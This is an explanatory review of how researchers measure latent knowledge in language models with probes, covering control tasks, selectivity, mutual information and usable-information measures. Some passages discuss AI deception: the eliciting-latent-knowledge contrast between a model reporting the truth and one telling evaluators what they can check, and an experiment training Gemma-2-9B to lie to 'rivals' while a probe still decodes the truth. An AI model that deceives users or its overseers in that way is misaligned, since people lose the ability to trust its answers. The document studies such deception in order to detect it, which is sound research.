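# Measuring latent knowledge by how few examples a probe needs to extract it

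## What does it mean for a model to know something it does not say?

Latent knowledge is information or ability that an AI model has but does not show in its ordinary answers. Most research on it concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots, and much of that research uses probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a fact or property from the numbers a model computes internally. Some probes need far more examples than others. Since about 2020, several groups have built measures on the idea that the fewer examples a probe or a short round of further training needs, the more the model already knew.

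AI safety researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano and colleagues set out in 2021. As *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) frames it, a model may have internal features that track the truth while its outputs suit whatever an evaluator can observe. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. The two give identical answers wherever the judge sees enough to be right, so an evaluator cannot tell them apart by checking answers in those cases.

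### From a prompt to a probe

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, several thousand long in a mid-sized model, which the next layer turns into a new list. These numbers are called activations, and together they are the model's representation of the input at that layer. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token, and a user sees only the resulting text.

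Suppose a model is asked whether short statements such as "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal" are true or false, and it is right half the time, no better than chance. It might still be able to tell true statements from false ones. Elicitation is any method of bringing out such an ability. Zero-shot elicitation means asking the model directly, with no worked examples and no training. A tester can also put a few worked examples in the prompt, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that its weights (the stored numbers that determine its computations) change. Probing reads the model's activations without changing its weights.

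The way a model is tested can reverse the conclusion about what it knows. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reviews one such dispute about grammar. Lakretz and colleagues tested GPT-2-XL on verb agreement in sentences with one clause nested inside another, and its performance fell below chance when they lengthened the inner clause by three words. The model received none of the instructions, examples or feedback that their human subjects had been given. When Lampinen put several example sentences before each test item, Chinchilla, a different and larger model, beat the humans even on the hardest sentences. The change of model may account for some of that improvement. But Lampinen also found that people scored near chance the first few times they saw these structures, so a model's failure on a zero-shot test may partly reflect unfamiliarity with the task.

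To build a probe for the true-or-false model, a researcher collects statements, labels each one, runs them through the model and saves the activations at one layer. The researcher then fits a classifier to the pairs of activations and labels. The usual choice is a linear probe, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write as

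ŷ = g(W h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers that training adjusts, and g turns the result into a prediction. For a true-or-false label, W is one weight per activation. Testing the probe on statements left out of training then shows whether it generalizes.

Accuracy on that test set depends on where the researcher puts the cut-off between "true" and "false", so many papers report AUROC instead. This is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. A value near 0 means the classifier ranks almost every pair in the wrong order, which takes as much information as ranking them correctly.

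Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, tested a real version of the example. A prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, for giving allies the true bit and rivals the opposite, until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the test. A linear probe on the final layer, fitted to about 700 labelled trials of both kinds, still ranked the rival trials perfectly by the true bit, with an AUROC of 1.000 in each of three training runs. A probe fitted only to ally trials scored 0.006 on the same rival trials, an almost completely reversed ranking. On ally trials the true bit is always the rewarded answer, so a probe fitted to them could learn to detect either one. The reversal is what we would expect if it had learned to detect the rewarded answer. Jayabahu claims only that the bit remains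 decodable. Since the prompt stated the bit, the successful probe may have been reading a retained copy.

Facts that a model has to recall make a harder test. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. External methods can use only the model's token probabilities, while internal methods can use its activations, in this case through a linear probe. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which the internal score exceeds the highest external score. Across three open models and about 1,700 questions, the relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

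That is strong evidence of something the outputs do not show. However, the probe was trained on roughly 2,000 questions about other facts. It could not have learned the test answers from them, but it could have learned what a correct answer tends to look like in the activations. The 40% figure does not measure how much of that learning was necessary.

### Present, easy to extract, in use

"The model knows it" can express three different claims, and most disputes on this subject come from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

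The weakest claim is that the information is present in the activations, meaning that someone with unlimited skill could guess the label better with them than without them. This standard is easy to meet. Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that a street map of Toronto also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it.

A stronger claim is that the information is easy to extract, meaning that a simple classifier can recover it from little data. A photograph's pixels contain enough information to identify the person in it, but no linear classifier will learn to do so from ten labelled photographs. Unlike presence, which is usually yes or no, ease of extraction is a matter of degree. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the accuracy of a lightweight probe as the usual proxy for ease.

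The third claim is that the model uses the information to produce its outputs. A probe alone cannot establish this, because later layers may not use what the probe finds, so researchers have to alter the activations and see how the outputs change. Elazar and colleagues erased grammatical information from a model's activations and found, in Millière's account, that erasing information a probe can decode accurately does not always have a large effect on the model's predictions. Giulianelli and colleagues found that the model's verb agreement improved when they nudged its activations in the direction that made their probe's prediction more correct.

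Yetman tries to connect these claims. On this account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Yetman argues that a successful small probe establishes the first two conditions together, because if a child can follow the clues in a scavenger hunt, an adult surely can. The analogy supports the claim that a network as large as the model could compute what the probe computes, but it leaves open whether the later layers, with their actual weights, do anything similar. Millière describes probing as an upper bound on the relevant information that a model could use. That seems the safer reading, though a weak probe may miss some of this information.

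*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) found that researchers took good probe performance as a sign of the "quality", "readability", "extractability" or "usability" of information, often without defining these words. Barez and colleagues now distinguish appropriate uses of probing from inappropriate ones. The appropriate uses include establishing that information is present and comparing how strongly different layers encode it. The inappropriate uses include claiming that the model relies on the information and judging a model's alignment or safety from probing results, though they accept probes as detectors.

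Counting examples bears on the middle claim. Barez and colleagues describe the best-known measure of this type as replacing the question "can we extract it?" with "how easily can we extract it?" The early findings that Belinkov cites are mixed on whether models are more likely to use information that is easier to extract. Lovering and colleagues found that models tended to make predictions consistent with properties that were easier to extract. Tamkin and colleagues, however, found a mismatch between the features that probes read well and the features that mattered when they fine-tuned the model.

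### The price of a label in bits

The formal measures of ease are in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The entropy of a variable is the average surprise of learning its value. A statement's truth value has an entropy of 1 bit if half the statements in the set are true, but only 0.47 bits if nine in ten are, because guessing "true" would usually be right.

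Cross-entropy loss, the quantity that training usually pushes down, has the same unit. If a classifier gives probability p to the label that turns out to be correct, that label costs −log₂ p bits:

- at probability 0.5, the cost is −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit
- at probability 0.9, the cost is −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits

Confident mistakes carry a large penalty. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability p of only 0.1, the penalty is −log₂ p, or 3.3 bits. The loss is the average of these penalties over many examples. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that −log₂ p is the length of the message needed to send the label to someone who already has the input and the same classifier. The sum of these lengths over a probe's training is a code length, from which most of the formal scores derive.

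### Ten examples or ten thousand

Two imaginary models, A and B, both score 50% on the true-or-false statements when someone asks them directly. A researcher then fits the same kind of probe to each, adding labelled statements a few at a time. The probe reaches 90% accuracy after 10 examples on A and after 10,000 on B. The natural explanation for this gap, which the zero-shot test did not reveal, is that A's activations already separated true statements from false ones along a direction that the probe only had to find, while the probe on B had to combine features less directly related to truth.

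Donoway and colleagues draw the same contrast for fine-tuning, between eliciting an ability and teaching one. Both can start from the same zero-shot performance and end in high scores. They expect elicitation to need little information from the training labels and teaching to need a lot.

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit on average, so ten of them carry at most ten bits, enough to pick one rule out of about a thousand equally likely ones. A linear probe with several thousand adjustable weights could express far more rules than that, so if ten labels suffice, something other than the labels must have ruled out most of them. A single surprising label can provide more than one bit: if only one of eight equally likely rules predicts it, seeing it identifies the rule and provides three bits. But the mutual information between a label and the underlying rule is an average over all the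 labels that might have come up, and it can never exceed the label's entropy, although Donoway and colleagues write that it can far exceed it. Needing many labels is weaker evidence that the labels supplied most of the information, because ten thousand labels could carry up to ten thousand bits, but an inefficient learner may waste nearly all of them.

For a safety evaluator, the difference between A and B can matter more than the score they share. Suppose the true-or-false statements were replaced with questions about a dangerous procedure. If ten examples are enough to unlock the ability, people with few resources may be able to unlock it too, as Donoway and colleagues note. If it takes 10,000 good examples, anyone who wants the ability must first obtain them, which makes the barrier higher and more predictable. Measuring knowledge also matters for judging honesty. *The Geometry of Lies*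 (2026) defines a lie about knowledge as a denial by a model that knows the answer, whereas a hallucinating model produces a falsehood without knowing better. Applying that definition requires a measure of what the model knows that does not depend on what it says.

Several conditions would have to hold for the number of examples a probe needs to measure a model's latent knowledge. The narrowing down would have to come from the model, rather than from the probe's built-in preferences or a task so easy that any representation would work. Belinkov reports that probes can decode a good deal even from randomized versions of a model, so a raw count means little without a baseline. Control tasks with randomly assigned labels are one attempt to provide it. The examples would also have to distinguish truth from anything that merely accompanies it, which Jayabahu's ally trials failed to do no matter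 how many there were. Finally, both models would have to be tested with the same probe, training procedure and target accuracy, since a different learner could change the counts and perhaps their order.

A probe's need for many examples would also have to mean that the knowledge is missing. This condition is the hardest to meet, because a model may store a fact in a form that a linear probe reads badly but the model's own later layers read well. Yetman warns against inferring absence from a probe's failure, as do Barez and colleagues. Donoway and colleagues say their own measure does not capture "knowledge" in any philosophical sense, because a model can come to predict labels well without meaningfully representing the concepts behind them.

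## Why is the accuracy of a probe not enough?

Researchers usually used a probe's accuracy to measure what a model's activations contain, but they began to doubt this measure when they ran probes on untrained networks. An untrained, or randomly initialized, network has the same architecture as a trained one, but its weights are still the random numbers from which training starts, so it has learned nothing about language. If a probe does well on it anyway, its accuracy must come from information in the input text that survives the random weights, or from what the probe itself learned.

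### Untrained networks with good grades

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared how much grammar a network learns from different kinds of training. They used LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. They trained some on language modelling and others on translation or one of two further tasks, and left one untrained as a baseline. Then they froze each network and trained a probe to label every word in a sentence, either with one of 45 parts of speech or with one of 1,327 supertags, which are finer labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours.

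With probes trained on all the labelled sentences, the untrained network came within about 3 points of the best language model on parts of speech and within 8 on supertags. Zhang and Bowman then retrained the probes on 10% and on 1% of the sentences. The table gives accuracy in percent for the better layer of each network. The "most common tag" column shows a baseline that uses no network and gives each word the tag it had most often in the probe's training data.

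| Task | Probe data | Most common tag | Untrained network | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Parts of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Parts of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

On parts of speech, cutting the probe's training data to 1% lowered its accuracy by 2 points for the trained model and by 19 for the untrained network, which fell below the simple lookup. The two networks therefore differed clearly in how much data the probe needed, although its accuracy with all the data was nearly the same for both. "Few" examples is relative here, since 1% of this dataset is still about 400 sentences, or roughly 9,500 labelled words.

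Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorizing. An untrained LSTM scrambles its input but loses little of it, so a probe can still identify the current word and its neighbours. Given enough examples, the probe can memorize which tags go with which combinations of words. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from the activations, and the probes were more accurate on the untrained networks than on any trained one. The untrained networks' activations retained more information about the words but made grammar harder to extract, and with plenty of labels a probe could close most of the resulting gap in tagging accuracy.

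### Labels that only the probe can learn

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure memorization directly. They worked with ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, and constructed their main control task like this:

1. Start from a real task, such as labelling each word with one of 45 parts of speech.
2. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely to come up.
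3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever its role in the sentence. If "run" draws "adjective", it is an adjective everywhere.
4. Train a probe of the same design on the same activations to predict the random tags, and test it on new sentences.

ELMo cannot have learned these tags, because Hewitt and Liang invented them afterwards. A probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and remembering its tag, and on words missing from its training data it can only guess. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech on ELMo's first layer, the results in percent were:

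| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

The four probes have similar accuracy on the real tags, but the two largest learned an arbitrary list of word-tag pairs almost as well as they learned the real ones. Their 97.3% is therefore weak evidence that ELMo had sorted words by part of speech. Even the linear probe memorized a good deal. The probes also made different mistakes. The 1,000-unit probe often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang guess that it had combined "is a name" and "looks plural" by itself, which the linear probe was less able to do.

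In a harder task, the probe had to find each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. The control task randomly assigned each distinct word to point to itself, the first word or the last word, and kept that assignment in every sentence. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe's accuracy on parts of speech was 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained word vectors as input. By accuracy, the second layer was barely better than the untrained network. But it had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the second layer rely less on word identity because it is harder to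 extract from that layer.

That explanation is plausible, but the untrained network's score of 20.6 is a reason to be cautious about selectivity too. Barez and colleagues, who present control tasks as a standard check for safety research, write that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". But the untrained network's selectivity could have come entirely from the word vectors that Hewitt and Liang fed into it. Measuring what a layer adds therefore also requires a comparison with the untrained network.

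Control tasks apply less widely than their popularity suggests. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to build one for whole sentences, which a probe for true and false statements would need. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best possible model for a control task is a pure memorizer. Low or negative selectivity may also reflect only how easy the control is. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) reports accuracies of 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones for ELMo's lowest layer. That layer has no information about context, which partly determines the real tags but not the random ones. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity throughout training for two measures of sentence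 structure, even though it rose steadily on both as the models learned.

### Shrink the probe, or starve it

Both experiments suggested limiting how much the probe can memorize, either by making it smaller or by training it on fewer examples. Voita and Titov describe both methods as manual tuning and propose using a code length instead.

Shrinking the probe worked well on part-of-speech tagging. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 and accuracy fell by a tenth of a point. But the theory gives no reason to prefer 10 units. They chose that number by hand after looking at the selectivities, and for the grammatical-parent task they penalized large weights instead. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not help consistently. It is also unclear what "small" should mean, since the 10-unit probe has fewer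 weights than the linear one but memorized more random tags.

A small probe can also miss information that is present. On the grammatical-parent task, the probe with two hidden layers was still more accurate than the simplest probe (92.8% vs. 91.0%) after Hewitt and Liang tuned both for selectivity. They conclude that the simplest probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure. Others argue that a bigger probe is always better.

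Cutting the training data has the advantage of more closely measuring how much a learner must be told. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on about 4,000 and 400 sentences instead of nearly 40,000. For parts of speech, this raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that the real tags take fewer examples to learn than the random ones. For grammatical parents, accuracy on the real task dropped sharply.

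The amount of data used to train a probe can decide which representation scores better. Zhang and Bowman tested an autoencoder, a network that learns only to reproduce its input. With all the probe data, the version trained on 15 million sentences scored 93.1% on parts of speech, slightly behind the untrained network's 93.8%. With 1% of the data, it led by 82.3% to 74.5%. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar reversal between two layers of ELMo. With 461 examples, a probe on the lowest layer had a smaller loss than one on the top layer (0.75 against 0.87). With 474,838 examples, it had almost twice the loss (0.17 against 0.09). Each result is correct for its own amount of data, so a researcher who reports only one amount may not notice that this choice decided the ranking.

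### Linear accuracy and learning from few labels

The accuracy of a linear probe could stand in for speed of learning if the networks that scored well with one also learned fastest from few labels. Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, using image models that learned from unlabelled pictures by predicting some patches of an image from others. They scored each version with a linear probe trained on every label in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and again with a deep classifier trained on few labels.

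Among the versions that made predictions in two directions across the image, linear accuracy accounted for only 17% of the variation in the low-label score (R² = 0.17), and chance could easily have produced a relationship that strong (p = 0.36). Whitney and colleagues later summarized the finding by saying that linear probe accuracy was "largely uncorrelated" with accuracy when labels are scarce.

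The evidence does not support a claim that strong. Under the usual test for a correlation, an R² of 0.17 and a p-value of 0.36 imply a sample of about seven models, which is far too few to rule out a substantial relationship. The two scores also rank models from three different training methods in the same order. The models score 61.3%, 68.1% and 71.5% with the linear probe, and 55.2%, 67.4% and 77.1% with 1% of the labels, where an answer counts as right if it is among the top five guesses. The comparison changes the classifier along with the number of labels, so the scarcity of labels may not be the only cause of the mismatch. Hénaff and colleagues themselves call linear accuracy "only partially predictive" of learning from few labels. That seems right, and it still makes accuracy an unreliable substitute for testing with few labels.

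### Does the problem persist in current models?

A probe's accuracy can mislead, though how badly depends on the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Similarly, a simple probe on a version of the language model BERT with fully random weights could predict, with nontrivial accuracy, whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The paper proposes testing every probing result against a randomized copy of the network. This comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects substantially smaller.

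In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), probes that compared two numbers scored 0.86 to 0.89 on language models before any training. The paper's explanation is close to Zhang and Bowman's. The test used new pairs of numbers, but the individual numbers had appeared in the probe's training data, so the probe could have learned a value for each one without the model representing the comparison.

In other studies, training makes a much bigger difference. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three models with 4 to 7 billion weights for readable features, and scored 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights and 0.76 to 0.84 with trained ones. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) altered a 32-billion-weight model's activations and trained probes to decode the change. Their accuracy rose from 18.3% at step 0 to 76.9% after 8.4 billion tokens of training. Training made almost no difference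 in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which studied a network that designs drug molecules. Probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, even though only the trained one could produce good molecules. Because the baseline score varies this much, it has to be measured for each task.

Several recent papers use a weaker check, shuffling the training labels at random and retraining the probe. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), this lowered accuracy on a three-way task across 13 models from between 0.69 and 0.91 to about 0.33, which is chance. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, the random tags stayed with the same word from training to test, so a probe could score well by memorizing them. Shuffled labels, by contrast, follow no rule, so even a probe that memorizes everything will fall to chance on new examples. The number comparisons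 in *Learning to Read Out* show how much this check can miss, since the probes stayed below 0.56 with shuffled labels while the untrained networks scored almost 0.9.

A better control lets the probe use the suspected shortcut but nothing else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to sort activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning into successes and failures. Success was more common at some positions in the text than at others, so a probe might have learned only to detect position. The paper therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone could not have produced the margin.

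## Can we measure how much information the activations contain?

A probe's accuracy depends on both the activations and the probe, and control tasks separate the two only roughly. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues defined the amount of information in the activations without reference to any probe. They then proved that, under a mild assumption, the activations contain the same amount of information as the original text, regardless of what the network has learned. In response, several later measures try to quantify something more useful.

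### Why mutual information favours the best probe

Mutual information is the average number of bits that one variable provides about another, for an observer who has unlimited computing power and knows the exact probabilities. For a label T and activations R, it is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the label, and H(T | R) is the average surprise that remains once the observer has seen the activations. The English part-of-speech tags in Pimentel and colleagues' data have an entropy of 3.61 bits. If the activations determined every tag, H(T | R) would be 0 and the mutual information would be 3.61 bits.

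Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, because nobody knows the true probabilities. But a probe's cross-entropy loss on new examples puts a limit on it:

loss = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

Here p stands for the true probabilities of the labels given the activations, and q for the probe's. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the number of extra bits per label that the probe pays for its errors in estimating p. It is never negative, so the expected loss cannot be lower than H(T | R), and therefore

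I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − loss

The best probe on the activations of BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits on the English tags, which implies at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits of mutual information. A worse probe with a loss of 1 bit would have implied at least 2.61 bits, which is true but less informative. The best probe always gives the tightest bound, so the size of the probe doesn't matter. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes with randomly chosen settings and kept the one with the lowest loss on validation data.

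Pimentel and colleagues give the opposite advice to Hewitt and Liang. They call it a false dichotomy to ask whether the activations encode grammar or the probe has learned the task. The problem with their advice is its aim, which is to estimate mutual information. The advice is sound for that aim, because even an enormous probe cannot, on average, achieve a loss below H(T | R) on new examples.

### Why every network gets the same score

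The data-processing argument takes four steps:

1. A network computes its activations from the sentence alone. Processing a message cannot add information about anything else, so the activations hold at most as much information about the label as the sentence does. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality.
2. Suppose that no two sentences produce the same activations. An observer with unlimited computing power could then recover the sentence, for example by running every possible sentence through the network until the activations matched.
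3. Recovering the sentence is also a form of processing, so the inequality applies in the other direction too. The sentence holds at most as much information about the label as the activations do.
4. The two amounts are therefore equal.

The argument applies to untrained networks as well as trained ones, provided that the assumption in step 2 holds. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the extreme example of a system that assigns each sentence a unique number. That system's numbers have as much mutual information with any label as BERT's activations do.

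Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, point out that a mathematical problem with a single right answer already contains that answer in the information-theoretic sense, because H(Y | X) = 0 for a problem X and its answer Y. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out the answer from the problem alone. The same reasoning applies to true-or-false statements, since the wording of "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal" determines whether it is true. By this measure, even a network with random weights holds complete information about the truth of every statement it reads.

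Pimentel and colleagues supported the assumption in step 2 by arguing informally that two sentences are extremely unlikely to have the same activations, because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many possible lists of activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved the assumption for decoder-only transformers, the architecture of most current chatbots. The distance between the activations of two prompts is a smooth function of the model's weights, of a kind that is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with zero volume. For any two different prompts, they constructed weights that give different activations, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one, and they showed that ordinary training does not move the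 weights into it.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but Nikolaou and colleagues also tested real models. They compared the last token's activations for 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike. They also recovered the text from activations with an algorithm that works from left to right, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed activations. It reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error, taking 28 seconds on average. An engineer can still deliberately build a model that gives two prompts the same activations, for example by giving two tokens identical starting vectors.

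So the assumption looks safe for current language models. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. This is correct for information about the input, but recovering the prompt only gives the observer the original question, which they still have to answer.

How much information the activations contain is therefore a poor question, because they always contain as much as the text. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this conclusion. They wrote that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the activations. They urged researchers to study ease of extraction instead, though they did not try to define it.

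### What BERT adds to a list of words

Pimentel and colleagues also proposed a baseline, which they called a control function. A control task replaces the labels, whereas a control function replaces the activations with something simpler. Theirs identified the word and substituted a fixed vector for it, the same in every sentence. The gain is the mutual information that the activations have beyond this:

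gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

where c is the control function. Since c only removes information, the true gain cannot be negative.

They measured the gain for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, using fastText word vectors as the main control. On parts of speech, BERT beat the control in only five of the eleven. The table gives some of the results in bits, with each gain also shown as a percentage of the tags' entropy.

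| Language | Words in training data | Entropy of tags | Loss with word vectors | Loss with BERT | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 (8.8%) |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 (4.4%) |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 (4.4%) |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.06 (−2.0%) |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 (−4.2%) |

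This is partly because most words have one usual part of speech, so context adds little. Pimentel and colleagues therefore also tested dependency labelling, where the probe predicts the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object. BERT beat the control in all eleven languages, by between 1.2% of the labels' entropy in Turkish and 12.2% in English. These percentages understate the improvement. In English, BERT reduced the loss from 1.00 bits to 0.45, removing more than half of the uncertainty that the word vectors had left.

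The negative gains are more revealing than the positive ones, because an amount of information cannot be negative. Pimentel and colleagues attribute them to limited training data, which left the probe on BERT further from its best possible predictions than the probe on the word vectors. A second control supports this explanation by giving each word an arbitrary code, which the probe had to learn to interpret from scratch. A code and a fastText vector both identify the word, so in theory they contain the same information about its part of speech. Yet in Tamil, with 6,329 words of training data, the loss was 1.57 bits with the codes and 0.47 with the fastText vectors. The experiment therefore largely measured how easily probes could learn from each representation, rather than how much information it contained.

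### Can a probe still "just learn the task"?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction by rearranging the equation for the loss:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

A low loss, they argue, can come from high mutual information or from a low KL divergence, meaning the probe has learned the task. This doesn't fully answer Pimentel and colleagues, because a loss close to zero requires both. But the equation shows that if two layers contain the same information, as the data-processing argument implies, any difference in expected loss between them must come from the KL term. The probe came closer to the best possible predictions on one layer than on the other. Researchers who compare layers or models by probing are already comparing ease of extraction, even if they call it information.

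Zhu and Rudzicz also claim that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent ways to select a probe, but their experiments support this only weakly. They derive similar errors for both and report that the two criteria "highly agree" across more than 10,000 probe settings, but the rank correlations were only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They consider this good because accuracy and cross-entropy, which should measure much the same thing, were no more closely correlated in their data.

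Pimentel and colleagues doubted that probing made sense, given the data-processing argument. Hewitt and colleagues accept the argument but conclude that probing was never meant to estimate mutual information. Whitney and colleagues add that mutual information does not account for how hard a relationship is to learn. One variable can completely determine another even though a learner would need exponentially many examples to discover the relationship.

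### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, redefined information to depend on what the observer can compute. Their example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who cannot break the code.

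Xu and colleagues start by choosing a family V of predictors that the observer is allowed to use, such as all linear probes. They then define

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest expected loss that any predictor in V can achieve on Y, given X

H_V(Y | ∅) = the lowest expected loss that any predictor in V can achieve on Y without seeing X

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The difference is the usable information, or V-information, that X provides about Y. The family V must include predictors that ignore X, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

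With a restricted family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds. If V is a family of ordinary text classifiers, the encrypted messages have almost no usable information about the plans, and decrypting them increases it. Xu and colleagues similarly view the layers of a neural network as computation that makes information easier to use. Suppose half of a set of statements are true, and the best linear probe has a loss of 0.9 bits on layer 5 and 0.3 bits on layer 20. The usable information is then 0.1 bits on layer 5 and 0.7 bits on layer 20, although both layers contain 1 bit of mutual information.

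Usable information is also easier to estimate. A researcher trains a probe from the family and measures its loss. For simple families, the estimation error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. The researcher must state how large a probe the family allows, though the definition does not settle what that size should be. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property.

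Usable information does not measure sample efficiency, as Hewitt and colleagues state. It depends on the best predictor in the family, however many examples a learner would need to find it. If models A and B from the true-or-false example allow equally good linear probes given enough examples, they have the same usable information, even though the probe on B needs far more examples. In practice, usable information and sample efficiency are hard to separate, because a probe trained on too few examples performs worse than the best one in its family and makes the usable information look lower than it is.

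Measuring usable information also doesn't show how a system uses it. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems that both have one bit of usable information for a given family of predictors, though one never makes a classification error and the other is wrong half the time. Latent knowledge would look like the second case.

### An observer who has seen only some of the data

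Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, fill the gap by limiting the observer's data. They argue that researchers should define ease of extraction by how much an observer must learn about the task, instead of by the size of the probe. Their observer starts with prior beliefs and updates them on a set d of labelled examples. The Bayesian mutual information is

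I(R → T | d) = H(T | d) − H(T | R, d)

The first term is the observer's expected loss when predicting labels without the activations, and the second is the expected loss with them. Both are averages over the labels that actually occur, so false beliefs increase the observer's loss.

With no examples, the Bayesian mutual information is zero, because Pimentel and Cotterell choose priors under which the activations make no difference at first. As the number of examples grows without limit, it approaches the usable information for the observer's family of predictors, which equals the ordinary mutual information if that family includes the true probabilities. They are interested in what happens between these two points, and ask "how fast does the Bayesian MI go up?"

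The measured information can also be negative. Suppose someone offers worthless tips about a fair coin. An observer without the tips gives each side a probability of ½ and has a log loss of 1 bit per toss. A second observer trusts the tips and believes each has a two-in-three chance of being right. This observer's loss is log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.58 bits when a tip is right and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits when it is wrong. Since the tips are right half the time, the average loss is about 1.08 bits. For this observer, the tips provide about −0.08 bits of information.

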